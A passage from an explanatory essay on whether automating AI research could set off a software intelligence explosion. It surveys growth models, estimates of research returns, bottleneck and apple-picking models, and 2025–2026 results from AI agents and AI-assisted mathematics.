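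The first problem is how to count research effort. Ho and Whitfill used papers on language processing, but language models also contain ideas from other fields. Residual connections, a standard part of the transformer, draw heavily on work in computer vision. Counting staff and compute at OpenAI similarly leaves out the academic research the company uses. Universities have probably expanded their AI research more slowly than companies have, so including them would make the growth in effort look smaller and r look larger.

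Progress is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for language models, so they had to assume software had improved at a constant pace. They thought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might already have changed that pace.

Tadepalli estimates this number at 1.07. He divides the logarithm of yearly growth in the efficiency of running models (about 2.5-fold, or 0.92) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff at the leading laboratories (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86). Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, and that uncertainty alone accounts for 45% of the variation in whether his simulations produce an explosion. Efficiency grew fast enough in 56% of the simulations, but an explosion in his model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and 49%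 met both conditions. Tadepalli warns that neither the data nor the method can support a precise probability.

Even with better data, the equation may not apply to a software intelligence explosion. Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but a software intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. Eth and Davidson defend the equation with examples such as solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. That is decent evidence for the general pattern of diminishing returns, though those industries improved partly through production experience, and their products never added to their workforce. Ho and Whitfill add that if research also needs compute for experiments, the relevant value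 of r could be only a third as large, which would put all their estimates below 1.

On present evidence, r could be above or below 1, so an explosion is not the obvious result of automating research, but diminishing returns don't rule it out either.

### More researchers or better ones?

In the simplest version of the model, AI becomes more numerous without becoming smarter. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli sees the same feature as a weakness, because if only the total amount of research labour matters, then enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly say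 that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little.

In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, pays more attention to the quality of research. The model combines a forecast of when AI will reach certain milestones with a forecast of how fast it will improve afterwards. The milestones run from an "Automated Coder", which can do all the programming, to superintelligence. In the December 2025 update, the forecast date for full automation of coding is three to five years later than in the project's earlier model, largely because its members now expect less help from AI before that point.

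Once coding is automated, what happens next depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing and designing experiments. If better AI has better taste, each experiment teaches more, and AI research can speed up without more researchers. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts and put the results into this model. It found that taste, expressed as a multiplier on compute, doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One set of the model's own parameters had implied about 8 points. The faster rate raised from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which improving taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This increase also depends on an assumption about the parts of research taste that the test doesn't measure.

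The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to tell which ones drive a given result. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a model with eight. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. By 2035, most simulations show AI between a thousand and ten million times as efficient, even without fully automated coding or superhuman taste. These forecasts assume that compute keeps growing at its current rate, so they support the case for very fast progress but do not show that software alone could sustain the acceleration.

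The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply in *Quickly, There's No Time* implies that the project sees at least a 50% chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. An earlier start would not in itself make the takeoff faster, but Eth and Davidson argue that it would leave more room for software to improve and so make a high r more likely.

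### Each round takes time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency went straight back into research, but in practice AI improves in rounds. Ord therefore replaced the smooth curve with a series of rounds and proved that the series can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total and their gains add up to an infinite one.

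Whether self-improvement runs away depends mostly on how long each round takes. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Growth then cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gain in each round. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, with round n lasting 1/n^1.01 years, all of them together take about a century, and even small, dwindling gains can add up to infinity by the end of it.

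Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. AIs take over the work of doubling computer speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. Because each round gets shorter in proportion to the progress made, speed becomes infinite after four years.

Eth and Davidson had considered whether training could speed up in a similar way. If software made training 30 times as efficient, they suggest, a company could use part of the gain to finish a training run in a third of the time and the rest to train a model ten times as large. Davidson and Houlden tested this by having their simulated company give up one doubling of software to halve its training time whenever the pace of progress doubled. Their forecasts hardly changed. This is consistent with Ord's theorem,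 because their forecasts cover a limited number of years of progress, while infinite growth requires training times to keep shrinking forever. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the instructions and tools around itself, but he expects those to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

In the worked example, where r = 1.2, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 3 months by the thirteenth doubling, when efficiency is about 4,000 times its starting level. If no round could take less than three months, the smooth equation would become a poor guide from around that point.

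After that, if every round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would still outpace any exponential but would not become infinite in a finite time. If every round brought the same percentage gain, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than human researchers had sustained. Ord finds the steady exponential quite plausible. He describes an explosion that starts at the human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, holds steady at machine speed, and finally levels off near some limit.

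Ord's argument also weakens the link between r and the eventual outcome. Whether growth would reach infinity depends on the whole future path, so a value above 1 over a few years is evidence but not proof. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not by themselves imply a date when growth becomes infinite. Most of the practical concern remains, because Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. He notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, which he considers dangerous enough.

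### Can a million researchers work at once?

The parameter λ accounts for crowding among researchers but doesn't limit how fast they can make progress together. At λ = 0.6, each doubling of the number of researchers makes progress about 50% faster, no matter how many there already are. With enough researchers, the equation allows any amount of progress in five minutes.

Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that some steps in R&D have to happen in sequence, however many researchers are available. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and start again, probably several times. A good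 simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that lets researchers divide up work, do it in parallel and combine the results, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. The amount of useful research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

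AI research runs into this limit in at least two ways. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at the same time but can shorten each run only so far. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans and learn from one another's results. Lambert made a similar complaint after running many agents. In Trammell's model, though, the limit can rise as technology improves, and the outcome depends on how fast it rises.

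If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds, and r above 1 leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology, the explosion still occurs but is slower. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth keep accelerating.

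If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, self-improvement on fixed inputs will not explode in Trammell's model either. But if software has improved faster, self-improvement will no longer necessarily explode, so evidence about r can only rule out an explosion.

Trammell does not claim that the limit will bind. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. He expects a large but limited one-time jump from this. Individual AI systems could also get smarter, which would speed up research without adding more researchers to coordinate. But copies of the same model currently tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that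 a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

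## What happens if AI can do only part of the research?

Unlike Trammell's million researchers, who can each do the whole job, today's AI can do only part of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

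People have to do whatever AI cannot, so the pace of research depends partly on how much their work delays the rest.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. It builds on an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Productivity in farming and manufacturing rose so fast that both shrank as a share of the economy, and growth came to depend on services that were slow to improve. The paper suggests that computing may show the same pattern. Computers do arithmetic about a hundred billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

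How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. In research, for example, if σ is below 1, a brilliant analysis cannot make up for a badly chosen question. Aghion and colleagues show that in this case, automating a larger but fixed share of research tasks gives a one-time boost but does not change the long-run growth rate.

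Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much AI could speed up research. Machines, buildings and materials account for about a third of spending on research and development. If machines became infinitely good at everything that third pays for, research would go only 2.25 times as fast, with σ at 0.5. If AI could do just half of those tasks, and the rest still needed microscopes or particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

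AI that takes over work from people has far more effect. If infinitely capable AI did a quarter of what human researchers now do, as well as all the machines' tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if it did 90%, 225 times. These multiples apply at first, for a given budget, before ideas get harder to find. Jones also finds that a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however capable it was. If it took over 60%, it would need to be about a hundred times as productive as today's machines, and at 80%, about ten times. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On Jones's numbers, such AI would not speed up research tenfold if more than half of the human work had to happen outside the computer.

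All of these figures assume a σ of 0.5. An earlier study by Jones estimated σ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how results varied with the people who worked on them. The estimates were below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. Amdahl's law, which Lambert applied to teams of agents, also corresponds to 0.5. Jones adds an example from his own work. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same example and explains that this is because people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

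The example is good evidence about narrow tools but weaker evidence about AI that could also choose the matrix. Benjamin Jones agrees that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. But his paper takes that share as given. In self-improvement, the share would rise as AI got better, and the question is whether it would rise fast enough.

### Two ceilings

Tadepalli applies this task-based approach to AI research itself. His October 2026 paper, which supplied one of the estimates of r in the previous section, comes closer than any other work to expressing the dispute over gap-filling in equations. He splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability, written α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts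 as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats one excellent attempt at a task as equivalent to several adequate ones that each use less compute.

An invented project shows how the two interact when σ is 0.5. The project passes through 100 equal steps, each with its own team, and takes 100 days when people do everything. Then AI takes over 90 of the steps. The people from those steps join the teams on the other ten, which are now ten times as large, so each of the ten steps takes a tenth of a day and together they take one day. The AI labour is equivalent to 20 times the entire human staff. Each of the 90 AI steps gets about 22 times the labour of its old team, so together they take about four days. The whole project now takes just over five days, and research capacity is about 19.8 times what the staff had alone.

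Suppose AI then learns nine of the ten remaining steps. The same AI labour now has to cover 99 steps, which take almost five days. The people all work on the one remaining step and finish it in about a quarter of an hour. Most of them would be more useful helping with the automated steps, and when they do, capacity reaches 21, the sum of the two workforces (1 + 20). Automating the last step as well would add nothing.

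Suppose instead that AI still does only 90 steps, but its labour grows a hundredfold. The automated steps then take about an hour, while the human steps still take a day. Capacity rises to about 96, and no amount of extra AI could raise it above 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Capacity with AI labour worth 20 times the staff | Capacity with AI labour worth 2,000 times the staff | Ceiling set by human-only tasks |
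|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 96 | 100 |
| 99% | 21 | 1,695 | 10,000 |
| Ceiling set by total labour | 21 | 2,001 | |

Research capacity, in multiples of what the human staff could do alone, starts at 19.8. Automating more of the research raises capacity by 6% by itself, and a hundredfold increase in AI labour by itself multiplies it by about five. Doing both multiplies the starting capacity by about 86.

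In general, if L is the human staff and X is the AI labour measured in human researchers, capacity can never exceed either of these amounts:

- L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), which is the most that research can achieve with unlimited AI labour while people do the remaining tasks
- L + X, the total supply of human and AI labour

When σ is 0.5, the first ceiling is L divided by the square of the human-only share. Halving that share quadruples the ceiling, because there are half as many human tasks and each gets twice as many people. Below both ceilings, capacity is 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L). Once α reaches X/(L + X), capacity stays at L + X. In the example with AI labour of 20, this happens when α is about 95%.

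### Why a runaway needs both

For research to keep accelerating on fixed chips and a fixed human staff, both ceilings have to keep rising, and fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli links both to A, which here stands for the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A makes AI η% (eta) more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ% (mu). With λ for crowding and β for ideas getting harder to find, as in the growth equation, a runaway requires:

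- efficiency returns, λη/β, above 1
- capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), above 1

Efficiency returns and capability returns both work like r, but efficiency returns measure doublings of the AI workforce, while capability returns measure doublings of the ceiling set by tasks only humans can do. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the supply of AI labour grows, but research is held up by the tasks that still need people. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, AI can attempt almost every task, but there is too little AI labour to do them all. Aghion and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in the wider economy, where automating more tasks spreads a given stock of machines over more work. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because,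 in his model, only they add AI researchers when the number of chips is fixed.

In Tadepalli's model, research never becomes fully automated, but runaway growth is still possible if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks towards zero fast enough. In earlier work, Aghion and colleagues found that a fixed number of human researchers could sustain exponential growth if a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks were automated each year, because the researchers would concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Tadepalli's model lets faster AI progress speed up automation, which can turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

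*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy and finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Chan and colleagues see this as evidence that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they call it indirect because the study covers hardware as well as software. They add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

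Some historical evidence suggests that automation and improvements in machines reinforce each other. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), machines' productivity at individual tasks in key sectors of the American economy has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. In the paper's preliminary estimates, automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines that were improving quickly. The gains would have been much smaller if the machines had not kept improving after taking over the tasks.

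### How fast is AI taking over the tasks?

The ideal way to find out whether AI meets both conditions would be to list every task in AI research and record when AI learned to do it. Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates the share from time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days.

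To turn horizons into a share of research, he assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that research hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than some length falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles. The steepness of the fall, k, comes from METR's records of how long skilled people took to complete its test tasks. At his central value of 1.31, every doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did 10% of the research when the horizon was eight hours, they would do about 4% at sixteen hours and 1.6% at thirty-two.

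Part of the growth in time horizons came from more training compute, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software and counts only that. The calibration has six inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency per year | 2.5-fold | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
| Growth in research staff per year | 2.4-fold | 1.9- to 3.2-fold |
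| Growth in time horizon per year | 6.9-fold | 4.8- to 10.6-fold |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 46% | 31–71% |
| Steepness of the Pareto tail (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Capability returns equal k × software's share × the growth rate of the horizon, divided by (1−σ) × the growth rate of research staff, with both growth rates in logarithms. With the central values, capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling set by that share about elevenfold. Efficiency returns, reported in the previous section, are only 1.07.

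AI seems to be learning research tasks much faster than a runaway would require, while its efficiency is improving barely fast enough. The literature on weak links might lead one to expect roughly the reverse, since there the main obstacle is tasks that only people can do.

The capability figure of 3.45 is based on limited evidence. Tadepalli fits the Pareto tail to tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR's suite has only 15 tasks that long with measured human times. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. If he starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k drops to 0.52. With the other inputs at their central values, this would lower capability returns to about 1.4. A σ of 0 would also lower them to about 1.4, and both changes together would lower them to about 0.5, far too low for a runaway. No one has estimated σ for AI and human labour in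 AI research. Tadepalli takes his central value from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy.

A more basic worry is that length may be the wrong measure of difficulty. A researcher may need only a few minutes to choose which of five experiments to run, but that choice might be harder for AI than a day of programming. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which real research often lacks. If the work left for people is mostly short but subtle judgments, time horizons will overstate how quickly the human share of research is shrinking. The 50% success threshold matters less, because horizons at 80% have grown at the same rate.

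### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The results divided as follows:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of the simulations, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli considers this the more robust finding because it does not depend on exactly where either figure lies relative to the threshold.

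The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would have given a different number. The data describe past AI development and do not all cover the same years. For example, the figures for research staff mostly start in late 2022, while his main source on the efficiency of running models covers April 2024 to November 2025.

The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli combines four sources for this input. Three put growth at 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, to which he gives a weight of one sixth, found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and that the rest added only about 9% a year. Anyone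 who gave it more weight would conclude that efficiency is improving much too slowly for a runaway.

Besides relying on uncertain inputs, the model uses every chip to run AI researchers and leaves out the other two uses of compute, training new models and testing ideas. Tadepalli himself says that a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Because the AI researchers in the model never have to wait for an experiment, it probably makes a runaway look easier than it is.

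Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that one task, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. It is also unsuited to a world in which AI does all the research, which some forecasters expect within a few years. The ceiling set by human-only tasks would then disappear, and only the efficiency condition would remain.

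### What this means for gap-filling

In Tadepalli's model, AI becomes more capable only by learning research tasks that people can already do, which means filling gaps. As long as people do some of the research, runaway self-improvement is impossible unless AI keeps filling these gaps quickly. Gap-filling is therefore one of the requirements for a runaway in this model, whereas Dettmers presents it as the alternative.

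Filling gaps is not enough for a runaway. If AI only learned to do what people can already do, at no better quality and for no less compute, capacity would stop at L + X and progress would gradually slow as ideas became harder to find. A runaway also needs efficiency gains, which themselves extend a frontier because they get more research out of a given chip than anyone could before. Dettmers's conclusion that self-improvement will not run away therefore does not follow from AI being good at filling gaps. It would follow if efficiency returns were below 1, as he would presumably expect, since he thinks today's models are close to optimal. Tadepalli's interval for these returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so they may be below 1, but the data do not establish this.

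## Do AI systems find only the easy discoveries?

Tadepalli's equations put all improvements on one scale, so they don't distinguish between laboratories that reach the same efficiency in different ways. One laboratory could get there through a few deep ideas and another through hundreds of small adjustments. AI that is good at small adjustments would have much less left to do in the second laboratory. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this difference by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot is fast and cheap, and it finds apples that people have missed, but it can't reach the top of the tree.

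### How the apple-picking model works

Each apple is a possible improvement, for instance to the way a laboratory trains its AI. People can reach every apple. Agents can reach only a share of them, h, which hang lowest. The share of apples still on the tree is

apples remaining = h·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−h)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

where

- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent effort
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples

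The part of the formula that begins with h covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the rest covers the high apples, which only people pick.

Suppose people find apples at rate 1 and agents find them at rate 5. Suppose also that people have already put in one unit of effort, which leaves 37% of the apples unfound. The table shows what further effort achieves.

| Effort added | Apples left if h = 0.6 | Apples left if h = 0.9 |
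|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| One unit of agent effort | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Two units of agent effort | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| One unit of agent effort and one of human effort | 5.5% | 1.4% |

With h = 0.6, the agents' first unit of effort clears more than half of the apples people had left. Their second clears almost none, because nearly all the remaining apples are too high for them to reach. Another unit of human effort would clear 63% of the remaining apples. The agents need a stronger AI model to get much further. If that model has a reach of 0.9, the share of apples left soon drops to about 4%, and then the agents stall again.

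A laboratory with this tree should spend on agents first, because they are cheaper per apple, and switch to people once a little extra spending on either would yield the same number of apples. With h = 0.6, it should switch after only about 0.36 units of agent effort.

In most of the growth models described so far, better AI speeds up or replaces human researchers, and the faster pace lasts. Here, each new AI model brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human rate. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice because companies release new models often.

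The model also offers a way to measure agents. If people and agents start on identical untouched trees with the same budget, the agents lead at first and people overtake them later. With h = 0.6, this happens after about 0.9 units. Cunningham and Shetty liken this crossing point to METR's time horizon. They estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm about as much as a professional would in a month. Elsewhere in the same note, they give the figure as a week. Running the agent twice would not double the gain.

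Agents that work on AI research can also raise the reach of their successors. Suppose each generation picks every apple it can reach, and the harvest determines how high the next generation can reach. Write f(h) for how densely apples hang at height h, and b for the extra reach that each additional apple gives the next generation. Progress sustains itself without people if

b × f(h) > 1

If the product is 1.2, a one-step rise in reach leads to further rises of 1.2 steps, 1.44 steps and so on. If it is 0.8, the further rises shrink and add up to four steps. The condition assumes that people have not already picked the apples just above the agents' reach. If they have picked half of them, the product must exceed 2. In terms of time horizons, each doubling of the agents' horizon must produce improvements that more than double the horizon of the next generation.

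This condition resembles r > 1, but the density of apples can vary with height. A thick cluster could let several generations climb higher before they reach bare branches.

In this model, an apple counts as low if an AI agent can reach it, even if people find it hard to reach. A defender of the model can therefore explain any AI discovery by saying that the apple hung lower than everyone thought. The timing of discoveries is a better test. If the model is right, agents that keep working should soon stop making progress, and progress should resume when a stronger AI is used.

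### Agents at work on AI research

Cunningham and Shetty support their model with cases up to early 2026 in which agents beat the best known solution to a well-studied problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs and an evolutionary process develops the most successful ones, made a core routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. It also found a better rule for scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, made a routine used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task accepted the result, though they described its strategy as similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

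The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a project called autoresearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Each trial runs on one chip for about five minutes, and the agent keeps a change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept around 20. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. He said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking, and that the agent seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas. Most of the kept changes adjusted settings. Some changed the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. A new seed does not improve the training method, so part of the measured gain may have been luck.

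The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model to GPT-2's standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Entrants credit AI systems with help on four recent records. Cunningham and Shetty list what individual changes contributed, including the changes behind two of those four records.

| Change | Found by | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
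| Several known techniques combined | People | 32% |
| FlexAttention, imported from another project | People | 30% |
| Muon, a new method of adjusting the model during training | People | 21% |
| Skip connections adapted from computer vision | People | 8% |
| A newer version of the PyTorch software | People | 8% |
| Faster library calls in place of slow loops | AI system | about 1.2% |
| Two chip operations merged into one | AI system | about 0.9% |

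Muon is the best example of a hard discovery. It came from original mathematical work, and developers have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But the two largest speed-ups in the table came from techniques that already existed elsewhere, so an improvement can be large without being original. The AI systems may also look less capable than they are because people had already found the easiest large gains.

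These cases are good evidence that agents in early 2026 mostly found shallow improvements, but weaker evidence that the agents had stalled. Observing a stall would require restarting the same agent from where it finished and seeing whether it found much more. Cunningham and Shetty do not report such a run for any of these cases. Their closest evidence is from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both human experts and agents have attempted. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, and people eventually overtook them.

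Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do best where ideas are cheap to test, such as in improving the prompts and tools around a finished model. They expect less from agents in pre-training, the long first stage of making a model, because finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, takes the apple-picking model to imply that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model doesn't establish this, because it doesn't specify what puts an apple out of reach. Iyer makes an exception for fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

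### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics at first seemed to fit the model well, because a claimed breakthrough turned out to be plain gap-filling. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, the mathematician who runs the list of problems replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers he did not know about.

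The following month, mathematicians published AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have matched any single result with a few months' work.

The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point in early 2026. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote, he said that people had solved fifty-odd Erdős problems with AI's help and that about six hundred remained. He compared AI tools to machines in a mountain range that can jump two metres high. They had cleared the lowest walls and would perhaps clear a few more after the next big advance. He said the tools were bad at making the partial progress through which mathematicians usually approach a hard problem.

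Within months AI was solving much harder problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the change to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem to be resolved this way. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. The successful searches would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's public prices. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

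On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and got 372 families of results, using an average of three hours of computing per solution. By one ranking, the results included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. One of these was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

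The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

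Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI settled how fast two large grids of numbers can be multiplied, an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI. For grids with n rows and n columns, the textbook method needs roughly n³ steps. Over more than fifty years, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it eventually to reach 2. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, and its November paper proved that no exact method can go lower, so the old expectation was false (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). By comparison, AlphaEvolve made news in 2025 by multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49 (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*).

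The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that AI could prove any lower limit above 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected this to be much easier than P versus NP, the central open problem of his field. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of that problem. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" that researchers had been unable to solve since the late 1970s.

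On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model constructed spaces that deform continuously but not smoothly into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the accompanying papers describe infinitely many.

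An earlier sign came from cryptography. In July Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had already examined HAWK for two years. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes one of the prompts given to the model: "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The work cost about $100,000.

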